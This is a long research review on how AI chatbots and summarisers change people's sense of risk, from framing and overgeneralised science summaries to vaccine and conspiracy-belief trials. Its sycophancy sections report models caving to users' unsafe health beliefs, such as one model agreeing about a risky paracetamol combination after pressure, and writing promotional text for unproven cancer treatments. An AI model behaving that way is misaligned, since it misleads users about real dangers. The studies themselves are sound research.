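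Another method summarised the beginning, middle and end separately and joined the pieces. It covered more of the review, but label changes rose to 15.1%. Suppressing negative words would be a bad idea for news about hazards even if it worked better, since "contaminated" and "fatal" are sometimes accurate. Summaries that favour the opening could also do harm if the caveats come near the end.

Framing includes the choice of facts as well as tone. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested for framing in this broader sense in 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. For one article, the human-written summary said that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had gone on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. One system's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" and left out the study. Three language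 models voted on whether each summary pushed readers towards an interpretation, and the researchers used 320 labels from human experts to correct the totals.

On this measure, human writers framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded both figures. Smaller models often scored below the human writers, partly because their sentences were too badly written to convey any interpretation. The scores are also less precise than they look, because they include a correction for framing that the voting models missed. Experts found framing in 16.3% of the summaries those models had labelled unframed, so after the correction no system can score below 16.3%, however plainly it writes.

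A more serious limit is that the measure does not distinguish framing that raises alarm from framing that lowers it. A summary about a growing meat scandal counts as framed, and so would one about officials calming needless fears over meat. A model could therefore exceed the human rate with alarming summaries, reassuring ones or a mix of both. One strength of the comparison is that it uses a human summary of the same article, which is close to what a person would otherwise have read.

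Human summaries also have a drawback as a standard. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) explains that human writers often deliberately add background that the source lacks, but common scoring methods treat these additions like a model's inventions. In the pill scare of 1995, one of the most useful things a writer could have added to the official warning was the risk of a clot in pregnancy. A method that checks a summary only against its source would count that addition as a fault.

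### How far a finding reaches

A summary can keep the tone of a scientific result and still claim more than the scientists did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping the group or quantity ("patients in this trial" becomes "patients"), moving a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

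Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was lower for Anthropic's Claude models, at 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither differed reliably from the originals in the statistical analysis.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with those that specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The digest is a demanding standard, since most people who ask a chatbot about a medical study would otherwise have read a newspaper or nothing. The comparison didn't include material from press offices or marketing departments, which have more reason to exaggerate than the digest's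 writers do.

Many of the broadened claims are reassuring. One trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Another trial tested the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people for 26 weeks, and Llama 3.3 70B called it an effective and safe option for them. A model that broadens claims this way will make a risk sound greater when a study finds harm and smaller when a study finds none.

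The measure also counts changes that few readers would notice. When DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers instead of "was associated", the meaning hardly changed. Peters and Chin-Yee treat any broadening as a fault because the user asked for a summary of that text. They did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and some may well have been.

Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies often increased the number of broad conclusions. The number rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a "temperature" of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and many chatbots don't let users change it.

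Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* offers two explanations for the exaggeration. Models may learn to overgeneralise from their training texts, because scientists do it too. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable, which would help to explain why most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. The study didn't test either explanation.

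A follow-up study suggests that more recent models may have the same tendency. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 one-sentence findings. Both models rated the findings as more credible than lay people did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively on a 5-point scale, and as applying to more people.

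The researchers also asked the models and human participants to choose from a list the best sentence for reporting a result about an imaginary treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement that the treatment "is effective" 52% of the time, while the human participants chose it 6% of the time. In one answer, ChatGPT-5 argued that a hedge such as "might" can "dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly preferred "this study suggests", as people did. This is indirect evidence about how the two models would summarise a paper, because they chose sentences rather than writing them.

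Across all the groups that Peters and colleagues tested, changing an unqualified present-tense claim to the past tense modestly lowered readers' ratings of how widely the finding applied, by about a third of a point out of five.

Outright falsehoods are rare in recent models' summaries of science. *SciZoom* (2026) tested summaries of scientific papers at several lengths and found contradictions between lengths in at most 0.4% of checks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers about research on microbes and cancer. But when asked about a study's methods, the models tested often failed to consider the size of the sample, the country it came from and possible errors in the paper. The bottled-water answer similarly left out a warning about smokers. Errors are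 more common in answers about current news, and audits of chatbots give better evidence on those.

### Why the results disagree

ChatGPT-3 kept the sprained ankles, while Gemini 3.0 Flash turned anxious posts into hopeful ones. Neither team gave the same texts to both models, so the difference could come from anything that varied between the two experiments. One obvious explanation is that models have changed in three years, and training on human ratings could well have made them more upbeat. Peters and Chin-Yee did give old and new models the same abstracts. They found that most of the new ones overgeneralised more and that Claude stayed close to the originals throughout, so a model's maker seems to matter as well as its age. All of the models in these experiments now have newer successors.

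There is stronger evidence that the instruction matters. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the same model the same anxious text, and asking it to write for a human reader instead of another AI agent cut the survival of anxiety from 96% to 27%. Asking DeepSeek for accuracy nearly doubled its broad conclusions. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story and allowed omissions, so the model practically had to choose which statements to drop. These experiments can't show how a chatbot would respond to a person who asks "should I worry about this?", because that is a different task from summarising.

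The texts also differed. A report on running shoes is a list of separate statements, so a summariser can do little except keep some and drop others. A post about a career change consists mostly of feelings, so a summariser can mainly change its tone. None of the studies of chains or framing used a collection of reports about outbreaks, chemicals or failing banks. The BBC articles and broadcast interviews must have included some, but the researchers didn't give separate results for them.

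Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each team measured. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which statements survived. Alessa and colleagues, and Ghafouri and Ferrara in their work on emotion, scored how the text sounded. Peters and Chin-Yee checked how far a conclusion reached. These can move in different directions within a single summary, as an invented example shows. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

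*Frightened parents are keeping their children at home after three pupils at one school developed kidney failure. Inspectors found a harmful bacterium in the school's water tank. Officials say the tank may be the source, but they have tested only one sample. The summer fair will go ahead in a nearby park.*

A chatbot summarises it as "Bacteria in a school's water tank have caused kidney failure in three pupils."

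| Feature | In the article | In the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional tone | Frightened parents | None |
| Threat | Bacterium in the tank, three sick children | Both kept |
| Harmless detail | The fair | Dropped |
| Caveat | "May be the source", one sample | Dropped |
| Statements that contradict the article | | None |

Researchers could assess the summary in four ways and reach different but correct conclusions. Those who scored emotion would find it weaker than in the original, while those who counted the surviving statements would find that the summary favoured threats. Those who scored certainty would find the summary overconfident, and those who checked for contradictions would find none. Current models could plausibly write a summary like this.

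It's hard to predict how such a summary would affect people's concern. Kasperson and colleagues thought that drama and disputes among experts both amplify a risk, and a summary like this removes the drama along with the officials' doubts. Models do tend to drop disagreement. When Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a text with three viewpoints on data privacy through their chains, fewer than one survived on average. But the summary also presents the cause of the illness as established, and readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study found retold texts more credible than the originals. Parents who saw only the summary might panic less than those who read the article, but they would be less prepared to hear that the tank was clean.

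## What chatbots say when asked how dangerous something is

Readers can check a summary against its source, but when they ask a chatbot how dangerous something is, there may be no source to check. The answer depends on what the model learned in training and how the question is worded. Researchers study these answers by sending questions to models, without human participants, and comparing the responses with experts' views, other models' answers, or answers to the same question in different words.

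### Above or below the experts

*Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, reports that language models systematically tend to overstate the effects of climate change relative to expert consensus. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, asked older models to identify the confidence level that the UN's climate panel had attached to each of 8,094 statements from its latest reports. The best accuracy was 47%, and the models consistently overstated the experts' confidence when it was low or medium.

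In one study, AI models rated computer security risks lower than professionals did. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 answers that a company might give to a security questionnaire, such as that it keeps a regularly updated list of about 85% of its software. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 50 professionals rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The models averaged 1.94 and the professionals 3.60, and the professionals' average was higher for every answer. But the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated (0.81), so the models mostly agreed with the professionals about which answers were more worrying.

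Pinto and colleagues conclude that models underestimate risk. But the company was fictional, so there were no break-ins to check the ratings against, and fewer than half of the volunteers worked mainly in information security. The professionals may also have discounted the company's flattering account of itself, while the models accepted it. If so, that would be a real weakness in a chatbot, since some of what it retrieves about a chemical will come from the manufacturer.

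Models can come close to experts when they have more evidence. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) imitated a Delphi study, in which experts estimate a quantity separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. They made each panel from five copies of a model, giving the copies the same briefing but different expert roles. On most quantities, these panels agreed with the human panels in three earlier studies, two about AI-assisted hacking and one about how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The model and human panels differed most where every panel was unsure.

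The panels also predicted how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, and these predictions were compared with published success rates. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tests, the predictions became little better than random guesses. Someone who types a single question into a chatbot doesn't provide a briefing or set up a panel, which may be why the sea-level result looks so much better than the results in the climate thesis.

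Studies of chatbots' answers about radiation have measured the quality of the answers rather than how dangerous they make radiation sound. *ChatGPT can provide patients with radiation protection info*, an article on the radiology trade site AuntMinnie, describes a test in which 12 experts rated answers to 12 patients' questions without knowing whether ChatGPT or a hospital website had supplied them. The two sets received about equal ratings. *Assessing Large Language Model Alignment Towards Radiological Myths and Misconceptions* reports that the smaller GPT-4o mini agreed with myths about radiation more readily than GPT-4o did. Neither result shows whether a model sounds more or less alarming than experts do, because even an adequate answer can differ from an expert's in this way.

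Studies that compare a model's ratings of vaccines, pesticides, food additives, infectious diseases or PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) with an expert's on the same scale are harder to find, but there is some indirect evidence about what to expect. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) uses patterns in written language to predict how risky people think each of 1,004 sources of risk is, including vaccination and nuclear energy. Lay opinion about hazards is therefore present in the kind of text that models learn from. Lay people tend to see chemicals as more dangerous than experts do, and *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic* describes a common intuition that any exposure to a toxic substance is harmful, whatever the dose. A model that learned this intuition would rate pesticide residues as more dangerous than a toxicologist would, but only a direct comparison could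 show whether models do.

### One estimate in many chatbots

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows that people who doubt one chatbot may learn little by asking another. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question came from a survey of AI researchers.

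The models' mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which hides some of the variation. A rough calculation from the repeated runs suggests that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still far below the researchers'.

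Estimates from newer models are even closer together. The spread was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released since. The average estimate did not reliably change.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had worked on the problem separately. Developers trained the models in similar ways and on overlapping collections of text, which probably included the researchers' survey. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the 10% is plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by later training, and warns that chatbots may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. If the true risk were 1% or 40%, nearly all of the models would be wrong, and someone who asked three of them would become more confident in the wrong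 answer.

Models can also agree for a good reason. They would presumably agree that smoking causes lung cancer, because the evidence is overwhelming. Users can't distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the chatbots' answers, only from human sources, which agree about smoking and disagree about AI. Kauk's result covers one question in one English wording, so it does not establish that models share an estimate for a new virus or a troubled bank. But the same mechanism could operate in those cases, especially in the first days, when all chatbots can find only the same few reports.

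The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, so users of a free chatbot might get a figure about half as high as paying users do. Letting models reason longer hardly changed their best estimate but raised the upper end of the range they gave. Chatbots would give a more honest picture of the dispute if they reported this range as well as their best estimate.

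### Judging a danger and deciding what to do

Chatbots' answers about danger mix estimates of risk with attitudes to it. Two doctors can agree that a mole has a 1% chance of being cancerous, but one may remove it while the other suggests waiting, because their attitudes to the risk differ. When a chatbot says "you should see a doctor today", the advice could reflect a high estimate of the risk or a cautious policy about small risks.

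*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated risk perception from risk attitude in three tasks: flying a drone through wind, assessing a patient in an emergency department, and investing money. In the emergency task, a model or person followed a patient's changing vital signs, rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how urgently to treat the patient. The researchers then estimated how cautious each participant's decisions were at a given danger rating. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 100 people took part.

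Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone-piloting task and the most cautious in the other two. It was also less predictable. When it rated the danger about the same in the emergency task, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models' attitudes fell within a narrow range near the middle of the human one, and none matched those of the boldest or most timid people. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings averages out the differences between raters. The small number of models also explains part of the narrowness, since any six participants would probably span a smaller range than a hundred. Still, if most chatbots gave everyone moderate advice, it would suit neither cautious nor bold people.

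Models can even perceive more risk than people do while having a less cautious attitude toward it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models expressed far more concern about health and safety risks than people do, but often did not match people's caution when they had to choose what to do. The same models could therefore seem alarmist or reckless, depending on whether a researcher scored their ratings or their choices.

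Simulated emotion can also change how a model responds to risk. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used two methods to make models respond as if afraid, then offered them a choice between a sure gain and a gamble. Under both methods, the models became more averse to risk, as frightened people do. The researchers induced the fear deliberately, so the experiment does not show that a user's panicky message would have the same effect.

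### How the question changes the answer

"Is this safe?" and "How dangerous is this?" are requests for the same information, but the second assumes that there is a danger. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much such wording changes models' answers when the evidence stays the same. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked matched pairs of questions about the treatments, such as whether a treatment is safe or dangerous for a condition, or whether it works or does not work. Another model then classified each answer by whether it said the treatment increased the medical outcome, decreased it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect.

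The two answers in a pair reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When Yun and colleagues asked the identical positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from chance variation in the models' answers or in the judging of them, and the wording added about four percentage points. The measure shows how often the conclusions differed, but not whether the negative questions produced more frightening answers.

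A question can also contain a false assumption. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, by Guo, Xu and Ritter, presents a test built from questions like its title. A model can answer that question helpfully only by accepting that the radiation is something to guard against. If it listed protective measures, it would confirm the fear without explicitly stating that 5G is harmful. Yun and colleagues cite research in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

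Psychologists have long studied another choice of wording, which is whether to describe the same fact as a gain or a loss. For example, a surgeon can say that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) cites studies from 1982 and 1993 in which the framing of identical facts changed what patients did. The framing a chatbot chooses therefore affects its user, and the framing of the user's question may affect the chatbot in the same way.

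In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how other kinds of framing affect models' decisions. They described medical emergencies, court cases and moral dilemmas in different ways without changing the facts, and the models changed their decisions 28.6% of the time on average. The three main models were small and fairly old, and even plain paraphrases with no slant changed about 18% of decisions, based on an average of the published results.

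The most effective framings appealed to particular values, such as protecting others, or made one option's consequences sound immediate and the other's distant. In medical emergencies, this contrast in timing changed 55% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, while paraphrases changed 13% to 42%. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase, which is a little surprising because Kasperson and colleagues listed drama among the things that make a risk seem greater to people. If the result holds for larger models, a user who writes that something could happen this week may sway a chatbot more than one who describes it in gruesome detail.

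Numbers in a question can also pull the answer towards them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that asks whether a disease's prevalence is more or less than 80% before asking for an estimate. Across this bias and several related ones, the judgements of three models from 2024 shifted by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Such a shift is minor for a hazard that affects half the population, but for one that affects 2 people in 1,000, an increase of even one percentage point would make the risk look six times as large.

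The words in a chatbot's answer can also mislead. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "unlikely". If a model calls a 25% chance "unlikely" and the reader takes the word to mean 15%, the reader will be less worried than the model's estimate justifies. The gap is smaller for positive words such as "probable", and asking the models to explain their reasoning did not close it. Giving a number avoids the problem, if the evidence is good enough to support one.

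### Agreeing with trust and with fear

Users often reveal what they already believe, and a sycophantic model tends to agree. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri et al., 2026) tested this on 14 models from 2024 and 2025. A scripted user sent each model five messages about either a standard cancer treatment, such as mastectomy, or an unproven alternative. The user asked what the model knew about the treatment being effective (or ineffective), mentioned a friend's experience, and then asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe (or dangerous). Next, the user thanked the model for advice it might not have given, and finally asked it to write promotional text for a blog. Another model scored each set of five answers for safety.

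Overall, 14.4% of the sets were unsafe when the user's view went against the evidence, compared with 5.1% when it agreed. The effect depended on the kind of mistake.

| Treatment | User's view | Unsafe sets of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unproven alternative | Distrusts it | 1.6% |
| Unproven alternative | Trusts it | 15.4% |
| Standard treatment | Trusts it | 8.7% |
| Standard treatment | Distrusts it | 13.4% |

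Misplaced trust in an alternative therapy raised the rate almost tenfold, while misplaced fear of a standard treatment raised it by about half, which could be due to chance. This is some evidence that sycophancy in these models made people's mistaken confidence a bigger problem than mistaken fear.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the serious failures involved the final message, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure contained promotional text. Frightened patients are unlikely to ask for a blog post, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how models treat them. The model that scored the conversations also matched the human verdict in only 73% of the pilot conversations. The choice of model mattered more than the user's view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two others each had one unsafe set in about 120, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B had 42 in 118.

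### What happens as a conversation goes on

Kouzy and colleagues sent the five messages either in one conversation or as five separate questions. In the single conversation, 5.2% of sets were unsafe, compared with 14.7% when the questions were separate. Yun and colleagues used almost the same script, without the request for promotional text, but reported worse results in conversation, where the positive and negative versions led to contradictory conclusions more often.

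Both results can be right, because a model that has just called a therapy unproven may be less likely to write an advertisement for it a few messages later, even if the way it describes the evidence shifts towards the user's view.

*MedPRESS* (2026) describes a test in which the user states an unsafe belief, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and family, and to articles or videos, and finally challenges the model directly. In one example, the user was taking two products that both contain paracetamol, which can damage the liver in overdose. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns and then agreed with the user, even though its instructions were meant to prevent sycophancy. The model would have passed a test that stopped after the first answer. A single example does not show how common such reversals are.

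*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, sycophancy in the models' reasoning rose under repeated pressure from 76% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 60% to 87% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 26% to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Average sycophancy across models fell on questions about clocks, mathematics and social stereotypes. The researchers think a model can gradually reason its way out of a fine visual judgement more easily than out of a clear-cut category. Danger also tends to be a matter of degree, so risk questions may be more like the medical images than the stereotypes, though the study did not include risk questions.

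These scripted users all argue, but anxious people often just ask again. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), which argues that excessive caution in health answers does harm, describes several bad ways to respond to anxious people. A chatbot can reassure them directly, which may bring only temporary relief, or it can increase their worry by going through one "what if" after another and recommending unnecessary visits to the doctor.

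The evidence on long anxious conversations is mostly anecdotal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes user complaints that ChatGPT's agreeableness makes health anxiety worse. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes reports of frightened users who became delusional, and whose chatbot kept agreeing with their interpretation of events instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. People with uneventful conversations have no reason to report them, so neither source can show how often a chatbot makes an ordinary worry worse.

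A worried user may also state a frightening belief while wanting a comforting answer, as in "this lump is cancer, isn't it? Please tell me it's nothing." A sycophantic model would amplify the risk if it agreed with the belief, and could attenuate it if it granted the wish. The scripted users in *MedPRESS* and in the cancer study each push one belief, so those tests don't show whether a model would follow the belief or the wish. Comforting answers can also do harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* cites research on people who received too much reassurance after a medical all-clear and then delayed seeking help for serious disease by months or even years.

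## Experiments in which people talk with a chatbot about vaccines, health and false beliefs

Researchers can send a chatbot questions to see what it writes, but to learn what people believe after reading its answers, they have people talk with it and compare them with people who read something else, chatted about something else or did nothing. In most of these trials, participants answer the same question on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and researchers measure how many points the answers move.

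Different trials measure very different things. A mother can learn that serious side effects of a vaccine are very rare (a belief about the risk), still feel frightened (fear) and have her daughter vaccinated anyway (behaviour). A chatbot could change any one of these without changing the others. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) asked people whether COVID-19 vaccines contain dangerous ingredients, which is a belief, and how concerned they were about climate change, which is closer to fear. The largest trials measured beliefs, opinions or intentions, but not fear. When their results make a chatbot look reassuring, it is usually because people became more willing to do something, and nobody knows whether they also felt calmer.

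### Early chatbots for COVID-19 vaccines

In the early COVID-19 vaccine experiments, people picked questions from a chatbot's menu and read prewritten answers. Altay and colleagues reported in 2021 that five minutes with such a chatbot made people in France more positive about the vaccines and more willing to be vaccinated. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, found increases of a similar size in Britain among people who were initially neutral or opposed.

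*Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a review of this early work, covers six vaccine chatbots, only one of which was tested in a randomised controlled trial. Every study that measured attitudes or intentions found some improvement, and none found a "backfire effect", in which some people become more hesitant. But none followed people for more than a few weeks, and the median study had 142 participants, so few that it could easily miss a small group whom the chatbot had frightened.

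There is also some evidence that a chatbot can change what people do. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) cites a randomised field trial in Argentina in which a chatbot that people could reply to led to more COVID-19 vaccinations than a one-way reminder.

### Chatbots against official leaflets

Human papillomavirus, or HPV, spreads through sexual contact and causes cervical and several other cancers. A vaccine prevents most of these cancers, but many parents hesitate to give it to their children. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada in March and April 2025. The parents said that their child had not had the vaccine or that they weren't sure whether the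 child had. On average, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One received nothing. Another spent at least three minutes reading material from their own country's health agency, such as Britain's NHS. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for holding back. The model wrote in its usual style to one of these groups and chatted with the other in messages of up to three sentences. The table gives the likelihood of vaccinating, in points above the group that received nothing.

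| What parents received | Straight after | After 15 days | After 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (may be chance) | 3.7 (may be chance) |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (may be chance) |

The immediate effects were 0.53, 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations. They were similar among the 930 parents who completed the trial and passed all its quality checks.

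In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a short talk with a chatbot did not beat official material. They also conclude that only the official material had a lasting effect, but the trial does not show that its effect lasts longer. After 45 days the official material was ahead of the usual-style chatbot by 2.2 points, a gap that chance could easily produce, and the trial had recruited fewer parents than planned. More parents also gave up on the chatbots. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents opened the survey but never answered the main question, compared with 9 in the group with official material.

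No group reported reliably more vaccinations than the group that received nothing, but only 82 of the children had the vaccine by day 45, too few to rule out an effect on behaviour. The odds of vaccination were 72% higher with the usual-style chatbot than with nothing, but the margin of error ranged from 11% lower to more than three times as high.

The effect on beliefs about the risk is even less clear. Before the trial, the parents rated side effects as their most important reason for not vaccinating, at 70 out of 100. The chatbots and the official material all lowered the average importance that parents gave to 13 such reasons. That average mixes worry about side effects with reasons such as the child's age and the lack of a school requirement, so a parent could become more willing to vaccinate without worrying less about harm. General hesitancy about vaccines did not change in any group.

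In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, the senior researcher, Guntuku, says that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". The official material is a better comparison because it is close to what a parent might otherwise have read. It also partly stands in for web search, since people who look up the HPV vaccine often land on pages from the same agencies. But they also see other results, including frightening ones, and choose among them. A trial in which everyone reads the NHS page omits those other results, so it probably makes search look better than it is.

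A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had much the same result. In October 2025, it recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and who were not already keen on the vaccine. Participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them, read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked with the model about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive chat raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. The brochure raised these intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points, and the differences between the chatbot and the brochure could be due to chance.

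The chatbot did produce very large changes, of over 30 points, more often. The researchers found this only in an unplanned analysis, but it would make sense if some people have one particular objection that a chatbot can answer and a general brochure doesn't mention. Another AI model checked all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims and judged 0.4% medically inaccurate.

Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier American trial in which a chatbot did beat a CDC brochure. The parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, so the chatbot may have done better only because it gave them more information. They also answered the final questions in the same session. In another trial that Sehgal and colleagues cite, a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but no more willing to have a colonoscopy. A few minutes of conversation may be enough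 to make people more willing to take an easy step, but not an unpleasant one.

The strongest result on behaviour comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a chatbot in China with the parents of girls in middle school, who could use it whenever they liked for two weeks. Sehgal and colleagues report that these parents were substantially more likely to book or get the vaccine than those without the chatbot. According to the German broadcaster DW, nearly half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with a fifth of the parents who received general advice. Health professionals may therefore have done some of the persuading. Parents with two weeks of access, rather than three minutes, also have time to think of new worries and return to the chatbot with them.

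### The World Health Organization's Florence

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a chatbot, Florence, which it presents as a digital health worker. Lan and colleagues analysed an early 2023 survey of 416 Americans who had used chatbots before. Participants talked with Florence for at least five minutes about three set questions on COVID-19 vaccines, then rated the chatbot, the WHO and their own willingness to have a vaccine or booster. Those who found Florence competent and caring were more likely to think that the WHO listens to the public, and those who thought the WHO listens were more willing to be vaccinated.

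This design cannot show that Florence changed anyone's mind. Everyone talked with the chatbot, so there is no comparison group, and the survey has no usable measure of people's trust in the WHO or their views on vaccination before the conversation. A person who already trusted the WHO would probably like its chatbot and want the vaccine it recommends. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

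The study's measure of "Chatbot-Use Risk Perception" covers worries about privacy and security when using Florence, not the danger of the vaccine or the disease. Since 84% of the respondents had already had a COVID-19 vaccine, willingness to be vaccinated mostly meant willingness to have a booster.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many current experiments follow a method from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In two experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change some participants' minds in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes on average. A comparison group talked with the same model about a neutral topic.

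Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who talked about their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the belief had come back. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

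Belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic also fell, by about 12 points. These theories are related to beliefs about hazards, but participants judged only whether a statement was true. The experiment did not measure how likely they thought harm was or how much it scared them. A person could stop believing that a laboratory planned the pandemic and still be just as afraid of the virus.

Two months is a long time for eight minutes of text to have an effect. The HPV chatbots' effect on intentions was clear for a much shorter time. This may be because a plan is harder to keep than a belief. People who learn why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave have no particular reason to forget it, while parents who plan to vaccinate a child have to deal with school holidays, a reluctant teenager and the effort of making an appointment.

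### What does the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one part of the conversation at a time to test which part matters. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people talked with GPT-4 about a theory they believed. The table gives the average fall in belief for the main versions of the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
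| Standard persuasive conversation | 10.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| People know in advance that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Model has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

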